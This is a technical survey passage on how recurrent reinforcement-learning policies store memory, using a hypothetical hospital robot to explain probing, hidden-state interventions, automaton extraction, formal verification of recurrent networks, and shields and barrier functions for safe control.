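A linear probe checks for one fact in the hidden state. The engineer records many hidden states h, labels each as clean or contaminated, and fits weights v and b so that σ(v·h + b) predicts the label. The recurrent network does not change. For the hand-built LSTM described earlier, the probe would only need the sign of one entry of h.

A probe can reach high accuracy by learning the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) tested this by giving words random labels. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2 percent accuracy, but it also reproduced the random labels with 71.2 percent. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that nonlinear probes are more prone to this problem. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes read parity from trained networks with at least 99.97 percent accuracy, while control probes trained on shuffled labels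 stayed at about 50 percent, which is much better evidence that the networks had stored the parity.

In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) used a probe to look for automaton states directly. They trained a network to predict from the history whether an agent would later satisfy its requirement, and gave the network's features to the policy. The probe, a linear classifier, recovered the automaton state from the network's hidden state with about 99.6 percent accuracy on two tasks for a four-legged robot. On a counting task, its accuracy averaged 94.1 percent and varied widely.

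Average accuracy, like average return, can hide rare failures. If the hospital robot spends 0.3 percent of its steps contaminated after an earlier decontamination, a probe that misreads all of those steps can still be 99.7 percent accurate.

A successful probe also does not show whether the policy uses the fact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for analysing neural networks, notes that a network can carry leftover information that its later computation never uses. Brozovich and colleagues report that the automaton state is readable, but they report no experiment in which they changed it.

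A poor probe score can also have more than one cause. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) probes an LSTM that flies an unmanned aircraft and sometimes has to hand over control. A probe trained on uninterrupted flights may do worse after an interruption because the LSTM has lost information or because it now stores the information differently. To distinguish these causes, the study also fits a separate probe to the interrupted flights.

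The network may not store the fact in the engineer's terms. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* argues that a hidden state can hold only the part of the belief that the best action depends on. The robot's network might store "go to the station next" instead of "contaminated". *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) found that the hidden states of fully trained policies move in cycles as the agents act. Finding such a cycle in the robot's network would show that the robot has a routine, but not whether its memory distinguishes clean from contaminated.

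### Changing the memory

Researchers test whether a policy uses a stored fact by changing the fact and watching the policy's behaviour. The most detailed studies of this kind concern Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agents' recurrent networks have hidden states laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers.

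In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the agent's memory to predict which way it would next step onto each square and which way it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that received only the board. They then built levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and its vector for a movement direction at the start of the long one. In the last layer, this made the agent take the long route in 98.8 percent of attempts and push a box along it in 80.6 percent. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 percent.

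In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan that predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) located the plan in individual channels, each holding one number per square, and classed 59 of the 96 channels as carrying planned paths. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference.

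The channels also gave better control than probes. Changing the box channels forced a different move in 86.3 percent of cases, compared with 82.5 percent when using a probe. For the channels that track the agent's own path, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 percent. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. They could not explain 21 of the 96 channels.

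These experiments show that the networks act on plans stored in their hidden states. But a Sokoban agent sees the whole board, so it doesn't need to remember past events. The experiments by Wang and colleagues are more relevant to the hospital robot, which does need to remember them. A linear read-out recovered almost every card count from their agent's summary. When they stopped the policy from attending to the summary, performance on the card task fell below that of an agent trained without one. The policy therefore depended on the summary, although blocking all of it does not show which stored fact mattered.

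An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. Suppose the engineer flips the LSTM entry for "clean" and the robot still enters the ward. The network may not use that entry, or it may also store the same information elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* warns in its subtitle that removing a single direction from a hidden state does not test whether the information is necessary.

### A history outside the sample

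The fidelity of an extracted machine is how closely its decisions match the network's, and researchers usually measure it on sampled histories. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, fits small controllers to a recurrent policy's decisions on sampled trajectories, partly so that the controllers can be used in formal verification.

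Suppose the robot's network has learned a slightly wrong rule. It stores a number m that starts at 0. Each decontamination adds 1, up to a maximum of 2, and each contact with a contaminated object subtracts 1, down to a minimum of 0. The robot enters the ward whenever m is above 0. In the sampled deliveries, the robot never decontaminates twice without a contact in between, so m is always 0 or 1. A machine with the states "contaminated" and "clean" reproduces every decision in those deliveries.

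One day a blocked corridor sends the robot back through the station, and then it touches a used trolley. The sample contains no example of a clean robot being decontaminated again, so we assume that the extraction fills this gap in the obvious way and keeps the automaton in "clean".

| Events before the ward | In the sample? | Extracted machine | m | Network's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | yes | clean, enter | 1 | enter |
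| d, c | yes | contaminated, stay out | 0 | stay out |
| d, c, d | yes | clean, enter | 1 | enter |
| d, d, c | no | contaminated, stay out | 1 | enter |

An engineer who read the machine would conclude that the robot stays out after any contact, but the robot enters while contaminated. Even perfect agreement on 10,000 sampled deliveries would not show whether the machine predicts what the robot does when a corridor is blocked.

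Queries would expose this error quickly because d, d, c is one of only 39 sequences of one to three steps made up of d, c and quiet steps. An error that appears only after 200 quiet steps, or only beside one particular bed, would be much harder to find.

A probe could help if the correct automaton is available. After d, d, c, a probe trained on the sample would read m = 1 as "clean", while the automaton would be in the "contaminated" state. The mismatch would show that the network's memory was wrong before the robot reached the ward.

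The designer can also avoid the fidelity problem by running the extracted machine in place of the network, so that the controller being read is the one in use. *Differentiable Exact Learning* notes that its proofs about extracted machines apply to the original networks only under further conditions. The machine may perform worse than the network, as it did in Breakout.

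## Can a policy with learned memory be proved safe?

In the blocked-corridor example, a two-state machine matched the robot's network on every sampled delivery, but the network still entered the ward contaminated after d, d, c. More test deliveries would reveal the error only if one of them contained a similar history. Formal verification tries to prove that no history allowed by a model leads to a violation.

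### The verification problem

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes verification as checking whether every execution of a system satisfies a specification. If one does not, the check returns that execution as a counterexample.

For an agent with memory, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, describe the system with three rules:

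xₜ₊₁ ∈ τ(xₜ, aₜ), oₜ = o(xₜ), (aₜ, hₜ₊₁) = r(oₜ, hₜ).

Here x is the environment state, a the action, o the observation and h the policy's hidden state. The environment model τ returns a set of possible next states, because a wheel may slip or a trolley may block the way. The recurrent policy r picks an action and updates h. A run is any sequence that follows these rules from an allowed starting point, and the system satisfies an LTL requirement only if every run does.

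The model contains no probabilities, so the system fails if any bad run is possible, however unlikely. For example, a policy that has a 0.02 probability of entering the ward while contaminated fails. To accept small risks, the designer needs a model with probabilities and a requirement such as "the probability of a violation is below 1 in 100,000".

A proof also applies only to the model, not to the actual system, as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues stress. If corridors in the model are never blocked, the history d, d, c may never occur in it, and the faulty network could be proved safe.

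The proof has to cover the loop of environment and controller, because parts that work separately can fail together. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving car making a sharp turn at low speed. A limit on its steering rate made it drift off its planned path towards a barrier, so the safety system braked. The steering limit was stricter at the lower speed, and the car could get stuck in the intersection.

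### What the proof must cover for the robot

The robot's requirement refers to contamination, which the environment state doesn't record. The verifier, the program that searches for a proof, therefore has to track the automaton state u whether or not the policy receives it.

Suppose first that the policy receives the automaton state u along with the position s. The policy is then a feedforward network, which has no memory of its own. With 400 positions and two working automaton states, the verifier can run the network on all 800 pairs (s, u), follow every possible next step from each, and check that no contaminated robot enters the ward. This check covers deliveries of any length because the robot only has to act in these 800 situations. If the network takes continuous inputs such as distances, the verifier can't try every value and has to bound the network's output over whole regions of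 inputs, but it can still do this separately for "clean" and "contaminated".

With learned memory, the verifier has to consider triples (s, u, h). At the ward door, the network should keep the robot out for every hidden state that a contaminated robot can have, and let it in for the hidden states of a clean one. The proof must therefore establish which hidden states can occur with each automaton state. An LSTM has far too many possible hidden states to list. Assuming that any h can occur with any automaton state doesn't work either, because some values of h must make the robot enter, and the verifier would report those as violations even if no contaminated robot ever has them.

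An explicit automaton removes this difficulty, but someone still has to model the environment, the verifier still has to analyse the policy network, and the labelling function still has to be correct. If the labelling function misses a contact with a used trolley, the proof holds for the recorded state "clean" while the robot is contaminated. If the designer adds missed contacts to the model, some run contains an unnoticed contact just before the door, and every policy that enters after such a run violates the requirement. The designer would have to bound the probability of a missed contact instead.

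### Unrolling the network

A verifier can handle hidden states by considering only the first k steps. It makes k copies of the network and the environment model, and connects each copy's hidden state to the next copy's input. The result has no loop, so methods for feedforward networks apply.

Most of these methods rely on the ReLU activation function, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which consists of two straight pieces. If x lies between −M and M, the equation y = ReLU(x) is equivalent to

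y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ Mb, y ≤ x + M(1 − b), where b is 0 or 1.

These inequalities force y = x when b = 1 and y = 0 when b = 0. Writing every ReLU this way turns the k steps into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The verifier adds the negation of the requirement, such as "the robot is in the ward and contaminated", and a solver then searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. Any solution is a counterexample to the requirement. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the requirement holds for k steps.

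The number of zero-or-one variables grows in proportion to the number of steps, k, so the number of combinations of their values grows exponentially. A network with 64 ReLUs needs 640 variables for ten steps, which gives 2⁶⁴⁰ combinations. Solvers rule out most of these in large groups, but in the worst case the solving time still grows exponentially.

Bound propagation is a much cheaper method. It computes a lowest and a highest possible value for each number in the network, then passes these bounds on to the next layer and the next step. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate it with a tiny network whose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between 0 and 1:

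y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), zₜ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + zₜ₋₁), with z₀ = 0.

The requirement is that the memory z is at most 2 after three steps. Since y₁ is at most 1 and y₂ is at least 0, the upper bound on z rises by 1 at each step and reaches 3, so bound propagation cannot confirm the requirement. In fact, y₂ is never smaller than y₁, so z always stays at 0. Bound propagation misses this because it treats y₁ and y₂ as independent. It can prove that a requirement holds, but when it fails to do so, the answer is "unknown".

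The MILP keeps the connection and proves the requirement. Hosseini and colleagues speed it up with adaptive splitting, which uses the quickly computed bounds to simplify the program before solving it. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the second ReLU never changes its input and needs no zero-or-one variable. Each variable removed halves the number of combinations.

### Guarantees without a time limit

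A proof that covers k steps does not cover step k + 1. To cover runs of any length, a verifier can look for an inductive invariant, which is a set of situations that contains every starting point and that no step can leave. If no situation in the set violates the requirement, no run violates it.

The hand-set LSTM cell described earlier has a simple one. Its value m starts at 0, jumps close to 1 after a decontamination and close to −1 after a contact, and otherwise keeps 99.3 percent of its value. Take the set of all situations in which

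- the robot is contaminated and m is between −1 and 0, or
- the robot is clean and m is above 0 and at most 1.

The robot starts in this set, contaminated and with m = 0. A quiet step shrinks m but cannot change its sign. After d, the robot is clean and m is at least 0.98, and after c it is contaminated and m is at most −0.98. m always stays between −1 and 1 because the two gates add up to 1. So every step stays in the set. If the policy enters the ward only when m is above 0.5, the robot never enters it while contaminated.

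The invariant doesn't prove that the robot delivers anything. Because m shrinks at every quiet step, a clean robot that takes too long to reach the ward would wait outside forever.

The faulty network from the blocked corridor has no such invariant. It adds 1 to a count after each decontamination, up to a maximum of 2, subtracts 1 after each contact, and enters the ward whenever the count is above 0. A natural candidate for the invariant pairs "contaminated" with a count of 0 and "clean" with a count of 1 or 2. But a contact takes a clean robot with a count of 2 to a contaminated robot with a count of 1, which is outside the set. Adding this situation to the set doesn't help, because the robot would then enter the ward while contaminated. Attempting the proof therefore reveals the error that the sampled deliveries missed, as long as the model allows two decontaminations in a row.

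These invariants were easy to find because we knew in advance what m meant. For a trained network, the verifier has to search for one. Hosseini and colleagues use two searches. The first starts from the initial situations and adds everything reachable, step by step, until nothing new appears. The second starts from all conceivable situations and applies the system's rules repeatedly until every remaining situation meets the requirement. Either search may never finish, so they limit the number of steps.

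Requirements that something eventually happens, such as "the robot eventually delivers", need a different kind of search. If a run returns to exactly the same environment state and hidden state before the robot has delivered, the robot can repeat that loop forever, which shows that the policy can violate the requirement. Hosseini and colleagues call such a run a lasso.

### How far direct verification reaches

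Hosseini and colleagues say that theirs is the first framework to verify full LTL requirements for agents with neural memory. Their version of LTL combines linear inequalities about the environment state, such as "the angle is at most 0.1", using "always", "eventually", "until" and other operators. Their program tries bound propagation first and then the MILP with adaptive splitting, with a time limit of 10,000 seconds per problem.

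The clearest comparison uses Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags in uncertain wind. The policy had two recurrent layers of 32 units. The lander's angle had to be below a given limit after a given number of steps. The table shows each method's time in seconds for a limit of π/30, or 6 degrees. The first method builds one large feedforward network, as Akintunde and colleagues did in 2019. The second writes the recurrent network directly as a MILP, and the third adds bound propagation and adaptive splitting to the second.

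| Steps | Feedforward unrolling | Direct MILP | With bounds and splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | timeout | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 8 | timeout | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

At five steps, the newest method was about 170 times as fast as feedforward unrolling. Hosseini and colleagues also claim that it is roughly ten times as fast as the direct MILP at larger numbers of steps, but they measured only about a fourfold speed-up at ten steps.

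Ten steps is still very short. The fastest method's running time rose about eightfold between five and ten steps. If it kept rising eightfold every five steps, a proof for the hospital robot's 40-step route would take about three years with a network of this size. This extrapolation is rough, but it shows why a proof for long tasks needs an invariant.

Invariants worked on some versions of Cart Pole, in which a cart must keep a pole upright. The pole's angle and the cart's position had to stay within limits forever, starting from one exact position. The program proved this for a policy with two layers of 16 units, taking under 12 seconds for each of the four angle limits. It found violations in under three seconds for a policy with a single layer of 16 units.

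A single layer of 32 units was much harder to verify than two layers of 16, although the total number of units is the same. The program found an invariant for the strictest angle limit in 41 seconds, took 7,571 seconds for a looser limit, and timed out on the other two. Any situation that satisfies the strictest limit also satisfies the looser ones, so the first proof covers all four limits. The timeouts resulted from how the program searched and are not evidence about the policy's safety.

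The third task, Pendulum, was to check whether a swinging pole would eventually come close to upright. The program checked up to 20 steps ahead. With one layer of 20 units, it ran for between 2,156 and 6,903 seconds. With two layers of ten, it finished one of four problems, in 8,626 seconds, and timed out on the other three. In Simple Spread, teams of two or four agents with 16 recurrent units each had to move to landmarks. The verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

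These networks are far smaller than the LSTMs in the cookie study, which have up to 512 units, and the one in OpenAI Five, which has 4,096. They are also simpler than LSTMs, which multiply their gates by their memory. Such products are not piecewise linear, so the method would have to approximate them. It already approximates the environments' equations of motion, which contain sines and cosines. A proof about the approximation carries over to the original equations only if the model allows for the approximation error.

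### Verifying an extracted controller

In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) extract a finite-state controller and verify that, which avoids having to analyze the hidden states. A finite-state controller is a policy whose memory is always one of finitely many nodes.

1. Train a recurrent policy, and extract a controller from it by quantised bottleneck insertion, the method described earlier. A memory code with B entries allows at most 3ᴮ memory nodes.
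2. Combine the resulting controller with a POMDP that models the environment. The controller fixes the probability of every action, so the combination is a Markov chain, a process with no choices left to make.
3. Use PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic models, to compute the probability that the chain meets the LTL requirement.
4. If the probability is too low, collect the critical pairs of environment state and memory node, and measure how random the controller's actions are in them.
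5. If the actions are close to random, train the network further on examples that start from the critical states. Otherwise, allow more memory nodes. Then extract a new controller.

The randomness test distinguishes two causes of failure. Nearly random actions at a critical point suggest that the network has had too little training there. A definite but wrong action suggests that the controller has merged situations that require different actions.

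Carr and colleagues give an example of the second case. An agent cannot tell three positions apart and must reach a goal with a probability of at least 0.9. The first controller has one memory node and always goes up, so it reaches the goal with a probability of only one third. Its choice is deterministic, so the method adds a second node. The new controller alternates between up and down and meets the requirement.

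They tested the method on grid worlds, with ten rounds of retraining. In the largest, which had 160,000 states, the agent had to avoid fixed and moving obstacles until it reached a target. After about 8,200 seconds of computation, the extracted controller had nine memory nodes and succeeded with probability 0.98. PRISM's own POMDP solver ran out of memory on a version with only 625 states. In a 25 by 25 grid, an extracted controller with 16 nodes reached the goal at an expected cost of 35, compared with 531 for a controller with a hand-designed memory structure.

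Carr and colleagues describe their policies as within 2 percent of the optimum. Their results support this for several small problems, but in one maze their policy had an expected cost of 13.29, about 10 percent higher than the 12.04 achieved by a policy from another solver.

The guarantee covers the extracted controller, not the original network, so it holds only if the designer deploys the controller itself. PRISM would correctly verify that the two-state machine extracted from the robot's faulty counter never enters the ward contaminated, but a robot running the original network would still do so after d, d, c.

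The method also needs a complete POMDP with a finite list of observations, which the designer of a robot with a camera rarely has. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write that extraction depends on rules of thumb for dividing the hidden states. The number of divisions can grow exponentially with the size of the memory, which restricts the approach to small networks.

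### What no algorithm can decide

A problem is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and gives the correct answer. Hosseini and colleagues prove that verification is decidable for piecewise-linear systems when the requirement covers a fixed number of steps, but undecidable without that limit. The proof of undecidability builds on earlier work showing that a recurrent network with unlimited numerical precision can simulate any computer program. Deciding whether one of the network's outputs ever exceeds a threshold is then like deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can do in all cases.

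A recurrent network running on a real computer has finitely many hidden states because numerical precision is limited. So an exhaustive search would eventually end, but it would take far too long to be useful.

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study whether a given transformer, which reads a sequence and accepts or rejects it, accepts any sequence at all. Many safety questions have this form, including whether some history leaves the robot contaminated and the network still makes it enter. The table lists their results. NP and NEXPTIME are the classes of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial and exponential time, respectively.

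| Restriction on the transformer | Can an algorithm decide? |
|---|---|
| none | no |
| precision grows with the logarithm of the sequence length | no |
| sequences of at most n symbols | yes, but NP-complete or harder |
| fixed number of bits for every value | yes, but at least as hard as any problem in NEXPTIME |

Most transformer policies use a limited window and fixed-precision numbers, so verification is decidable for them in principle. But with four possible event labels per step, a window of 512 steps has about 10³⁰⁸ possible contents.

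Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, trace the difficulty to how much a small transformer can express. They prove that some fixed-precision transformers are doubly exponentially smaller than any equivalent finite automaton, and exponentially smaller than any equivalent recurrent network or LTL formula. As a consequence, deciding whether a fixed-precision transformer accepts any input, or whether two are equivalent, is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require memory exponential in the size of the transformers. Extracting an automaton for verification does not avoid this problem in general, because the automaton may be too large to write down.

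All these theorems are worst-case results. A particular trained network may be easy to verify, as the two-layer Cart Pole policy was, and an incomplete method, which sometimes answers "unknown", may still succeed. The theorems show that no automatic method can be always correct and always conclusive for the unrestricted classes, and that an efficient one is very unlikely to exist for the restricted classes.

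### Progress in 2026

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes exactly which states a system of ReLU networks can reach. It represents each set of states as a hybrid zonotope, a shape described by some continuous variables and some that must be −1 or 1. The method links each initial state to the state it leads to, so it can also work backward from an unsafe region to find the initial states that lead there.

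The method does not make unrolled copies of the network, but its sets still become more complex with every step, because each ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative adds a binary variable. To limit this, Zhang and Xu treat only the most important of these ReLUs exactly and replace the others with a looser approximation. The approximate sets are larger than the true ones, so a safety proof remains valid, but the method may fail to prove that a safe system is safe.

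Zhang and Xu's main example is a pair of carts connected by springs. One recurrent network with four units approximates the motion of the carts, and another with eight units approximates their controller. Zhang and Xu follow the system to its fifth time point, which covers 0.4 seconds. The safety test applies only up to the chosen number of steps. The proof also applies to the network that approximates the carts' motion, and it does not account for that network's errors.

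Marzari and Marchesini give up certainty for speed. They argue that the main obstacle is identifying feasible hidden states, those that some real history can produce. Bounding each entry of the hidden state separately allows many combinations that no history produces, which leads to false alarms. They also prove that computing the exact share of hidden states that lead to a violation is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

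RNN-ProVe records pairs of environment state and hidden state during training, and trains a classifier to recognise feasible pairs. It then draws random hidden states, keeps those that the classifier classifies as feasible, and counts how often the policy chooses a forbidden action. The table gives the results for GRU policies that had to avoid obstacles in a grid. The exact method used the same classifier and had a 45-minute time limit.

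| Grid | GRU units | Exact method | RNN-ProVe, one million samples | Random hidden states, no classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.43% in 216 s | 1.42% in 0.03 s | 23.87% |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 13.37% in 0.02 s | 21.24% |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | timeout | 0.79% in 0.02 s | 4.94% |

The last column shows that infeasible hidden states made the policy in the smallest grid look about 17 times as dangerous as it was. RNN-ProVe also handled GRUs of up to 32 units in a task where two agents push a box together.

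Its estimates have a confidence of 99 percent and an error margin of 1 to 2.6 percentage points in these grids. They are precise enough to compare policies but far too coarse for a strict safety rule. The margin includes the classifier's error rate, and the best classifier was wrong in 1 in 10,000 cases, ten times a target of 1 in 100,000. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that very rare violations would require very many samples.

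The guarantee also depends on which histories occurred during training. If the robot never passed through the station twice in a row, the classifier may reject the hidden state that d, d, c produces, and RNN-ProVe would then leave it out of the count. The estimate weighs all feasible hidden states equally, so it does not measure how often violations would occur in daily use.

### What an opaque memory costs

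When the memory is an automaton, an engineer can check its table against the safety rule for every sequence of events before training begins. Retraining the policy doesn't invalidate this result, so only the policy network has to be checked again. But retraining a recurrent policy changes what its hidden state means, so an invariant that held for the old weights may be false for the new ones.

The policy network is also easier to verify when it receives the automaton state as input. Suppose the robot's policy also has a recurrent layer for navigation. The verifier can let that layer's hidden state take any value and check whether the network still keeps the robot from entering when the automaton state is "contaminated". If it does, the verifier doesn't need to work out which hidden states can occur. This shortcut is impossible when the hidden state is the only record of contamination.

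The designer also learns less from an unfinished proof when the policy's memory is learned. If verification of a recurrent policy times out, nobody knows whether the network forgets contamination, remembers it but ignores it, or is safe. The designer may have a proof for ten steps, which is one second for a robot that makes ten decisions per second. Beyond that, the designer has only tests and statistical estimates, unless a separate safety filter blocks forbidden actions while the robot is running.

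How much an explicit automaton helps a safety proof depends on whether other parts of the system are also hard to verify. For a robot that knows its position and receives reliable event signals, learned memory may be the only part that is hard to verify, and in that case replacing it with an automaton makes a complete proof possible. For a robot that has to recognise contamination in camera images, nobody can yet specify precisely which images might appear, and even a perfect automaton does not solve that problem.

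## Can one policy use both kinds of memory?

A hospital robot that can see only the room it is in needs to remember whether it is clean and where it last saw the decontamination station, the ward and any trolleys. An automaton could store all of this, but it would need very many states. In a building with 400 positions, recording where the robot last saw one trolley takes 401 states, including one for "not seen yet". Recording this for two trolleys, along with whether the robot is clean, takes 401 × 401 × 2 = 321,602 states.

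The combined design uses the two-state automaton for the stated requirement and a recurrent or attention-based network for everything else. In the cookie study, Toro Icarte and colleagues suggested using one kind of memory for high-level events and the other for low-level observations, but they did not test this.

### Inputs and update order

The policy has the form π(a | o, h, u), where o is the latest observation, h the hidden state and u the automaton state. After each action aₜ₋₁, the robot's program does the following:

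1. Read the new observation oₜ.
2. Run the labelling function on the step to get the events σₜ.
3. Update the automaton: uₜ = δᵤ(uₜ₋₁, σₜ).
4. Update the hidden state: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ).
5. Compute the action probabilities from oₜ, hₜ and uₜ.
6. If there is a safety filter, remove the forbidden actions, then choose among the rest.

The hidden-state update and the readout that turns the hidden state into action probabilities are the same as in the ordinary recurrent policy described in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026). An attention-based policy would add oₜ to its record instead of updating h. The automaton has to change state before the policy computes its probabilities. Otherwise, a robot that touches a trolley just outside the ward would choose its next action with "clean" still as input, and could enter the ward in that one step.

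| Step | What happens | Event | Automaton state | What the hidden state should hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | robot sees the ward door | none | contaminated | position of the ward |
| 30 | robot passes through the station | d | clean | positions of the ward and station |
| 44 | robot touches a used trolley | c | contaminated | positions of the ward, station and trolley |

After step 44, the policy can use the automaton state to determine that the station is needed again, and the hidden state to locate it.

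Recent work on agents for temporal-logic tasks mostly develops the automaton half of this design. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) builds the automaton as the agent acts and turns the information in the automaton's current state into an input for a policy that can follow many different formulas. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) applies attention to the sequence of formulas that describes the task, not to past observations. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) splits a formula's automaton into subgoals and includes a test in which agents observe only half of the environment. The current subgoal specifies what to do next but does not record where the agent last saw a hidden object.

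*Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) deals with LTL requirements and partial observability together, but it computes policies from a model of the environment and leaves model-free reinforcement learning for future work. These papers therefore provide little evidence about how well an automaton and a learned memory work together.

### An LSTM with a barrier function

In an early combination, described in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Liu, Mehdipour and Belta (2020) divided the work differently, using an LSTM to remember progress on the task and a hand-written filter to prevent collisions. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for requirements about continuous quantities, often with deadlines. They chose a recurrent network because STL, unlike LTL, has no standard translation into an automaton that records the history. In their first task,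 a simulated robot had to visit region A or B within steps 1 to 10, visit region C within steps 11 to 20, and always avoid a rectangular obstacle.

An optimiser produced 500 successful trajectories in about two hours. The LSTM, with two layers of 64 units, then learned to reproduce the optimiser's commands in about two minutes, through imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning.

During testing, four circular obstacles appeared at random places. The filter used a control barrier function for each one, a function b of the robot's state that is positive where the robot is safe. Here b was the squared distance to the obstacle's centre minus the squared radius. At each step, the filter chose the command closest to the LSTM's that satisfied

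b(next state) ≥ (1 − α) b(current state), with α = 0.7.

Because b always keeps at least 30 percent of its previous value, it never becomes negative. With an obstacle of radius 1 and a robot 2 units from its centre, b is 3. The next value must be at least 0.9, so the robot must stay at least 1.38 units from the centre on that step.

The controller succeeded in 99.5 percent of 1,000 tests. It took 0.058 seconds to generate a whole trajectory, compared with 12.8 seconds for the optimiser. The controller succeeded every time in a second task, which required repeated visits to two regions inside a safe circle.

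Liu and colleagues state that safety does not depend on the LSTM's performance, but this is true only of constraints that the filter enforces. The rectangle was part of the STL formula and had no barrier function, so avoiding it depended on the LSTM. The five failures in the first task could therefore include collisions with the rectangle as well as missed deadlines.

They trained the LSTM on the optimiser's commands before filtering, so that it wouldn't learn to avoid obstacles that existed only in the training data. The same separation would suit the hospital robot, whose automaton could switch on a barrier around the ward only while the robot is contaminated.

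### Shields

A shield removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. If the hospital robot knows its position and has reliable event signals, the shield may need only one rule: while the automaton state is "contaminated", it removes every action that could lead into the ward. If the robot sees only part of the building, the shield also has to track where the robot might be.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, do this with a belief support, the set B of all states the environment could be in, given the history. After action a and observation o, the new set is

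B′ = {s′ : the model allows a to lead from some s in B to s′, and o is possible in s′}.

For the hospital robot, each state s must include whether the robot is contaminated. If the robot brushes against a trolley that may be contaminated, B contains both clean and contaminated states, so the shield blocks entry to the ward. Once the robot has passed through the station, it is clean in every state in B.

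The shield's model lists the possible transitions and observations but not their probabilities. Before training, a solver finds the winning sets, from which some policy always avoids bad states and reaches the goal with probability 1. The shield permits an action only if every set B′ that could follow it is winning.

The safety guarantee follows by induction. At the start, B contains the true state and is winning. If the model includes every transition that can really happen, B still contains the true state after each step. Every permitted action leads to another winning set, and no winning set contains a bad state, so the robot never reaches one. The guarantee holds however the policy chooses among the permitted actions, even if the network retains nothing from earlier observations, because the shield keeps its own record. The designer therefore doesn't have to work out which hidden states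 can occur, which an offline proof would require.

Carr and colleagues tested shields in six partially observable grid games. In one, the agent must reach an exit while a faster robot chases it. The table gives the number of violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the games, with at most one violation per episode.

| Training | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
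| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

These counts come from REINFORCE agents without recurrent memory. The study also included an agent with a 40-unit LSTM. It reports that its main observations generally held for the other learning methods, but gives no violation counts for the LSTM agent.

The sudden switch-off shows a drawback of shielding. A policy trained with a shield never experiences the result of a forbidden action, so it may not learn to avoid that action. The hospital robot's network could likewise fail to learn to stay out of the ward while contaminated, and its designer would then have to keep the shield running after training.

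Giving the policy the shield's information was not an adequate substitute for shielding. In one game, an unshielded agent that received the observation, the belief support and the list of permitted actions still performed much worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation.

Computing the shields took between 2 and 167 seconds for games with 37 to 5,976 states. Larger environments are difficult because each additional state doubles the number of possible sets B. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the environment into parts and computes a shield for each. A hospital, for example, could have one shield per wing. Each part also includes the states just outside its boundary, so the shield can check whether leaving is safe. Carr et al. report that this keeps agents safe in environments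 two orders of magnitude larger than other model-based methods can handle.

### When the filter fails

The policy and the shield can fail together if they rely on the same event detector. If the detector misses a contact with a used trolley, the policy receives "clean" as input and the shield allows entry to the ward.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) makes the shield more cautious by replacing the detector's single estimate with a set of possible states that contains the true state with a chosen probability. The shield then permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. If a camera image leaves it unclear whether the gripper touched the trolley, the robot has to decontaminate before entering.

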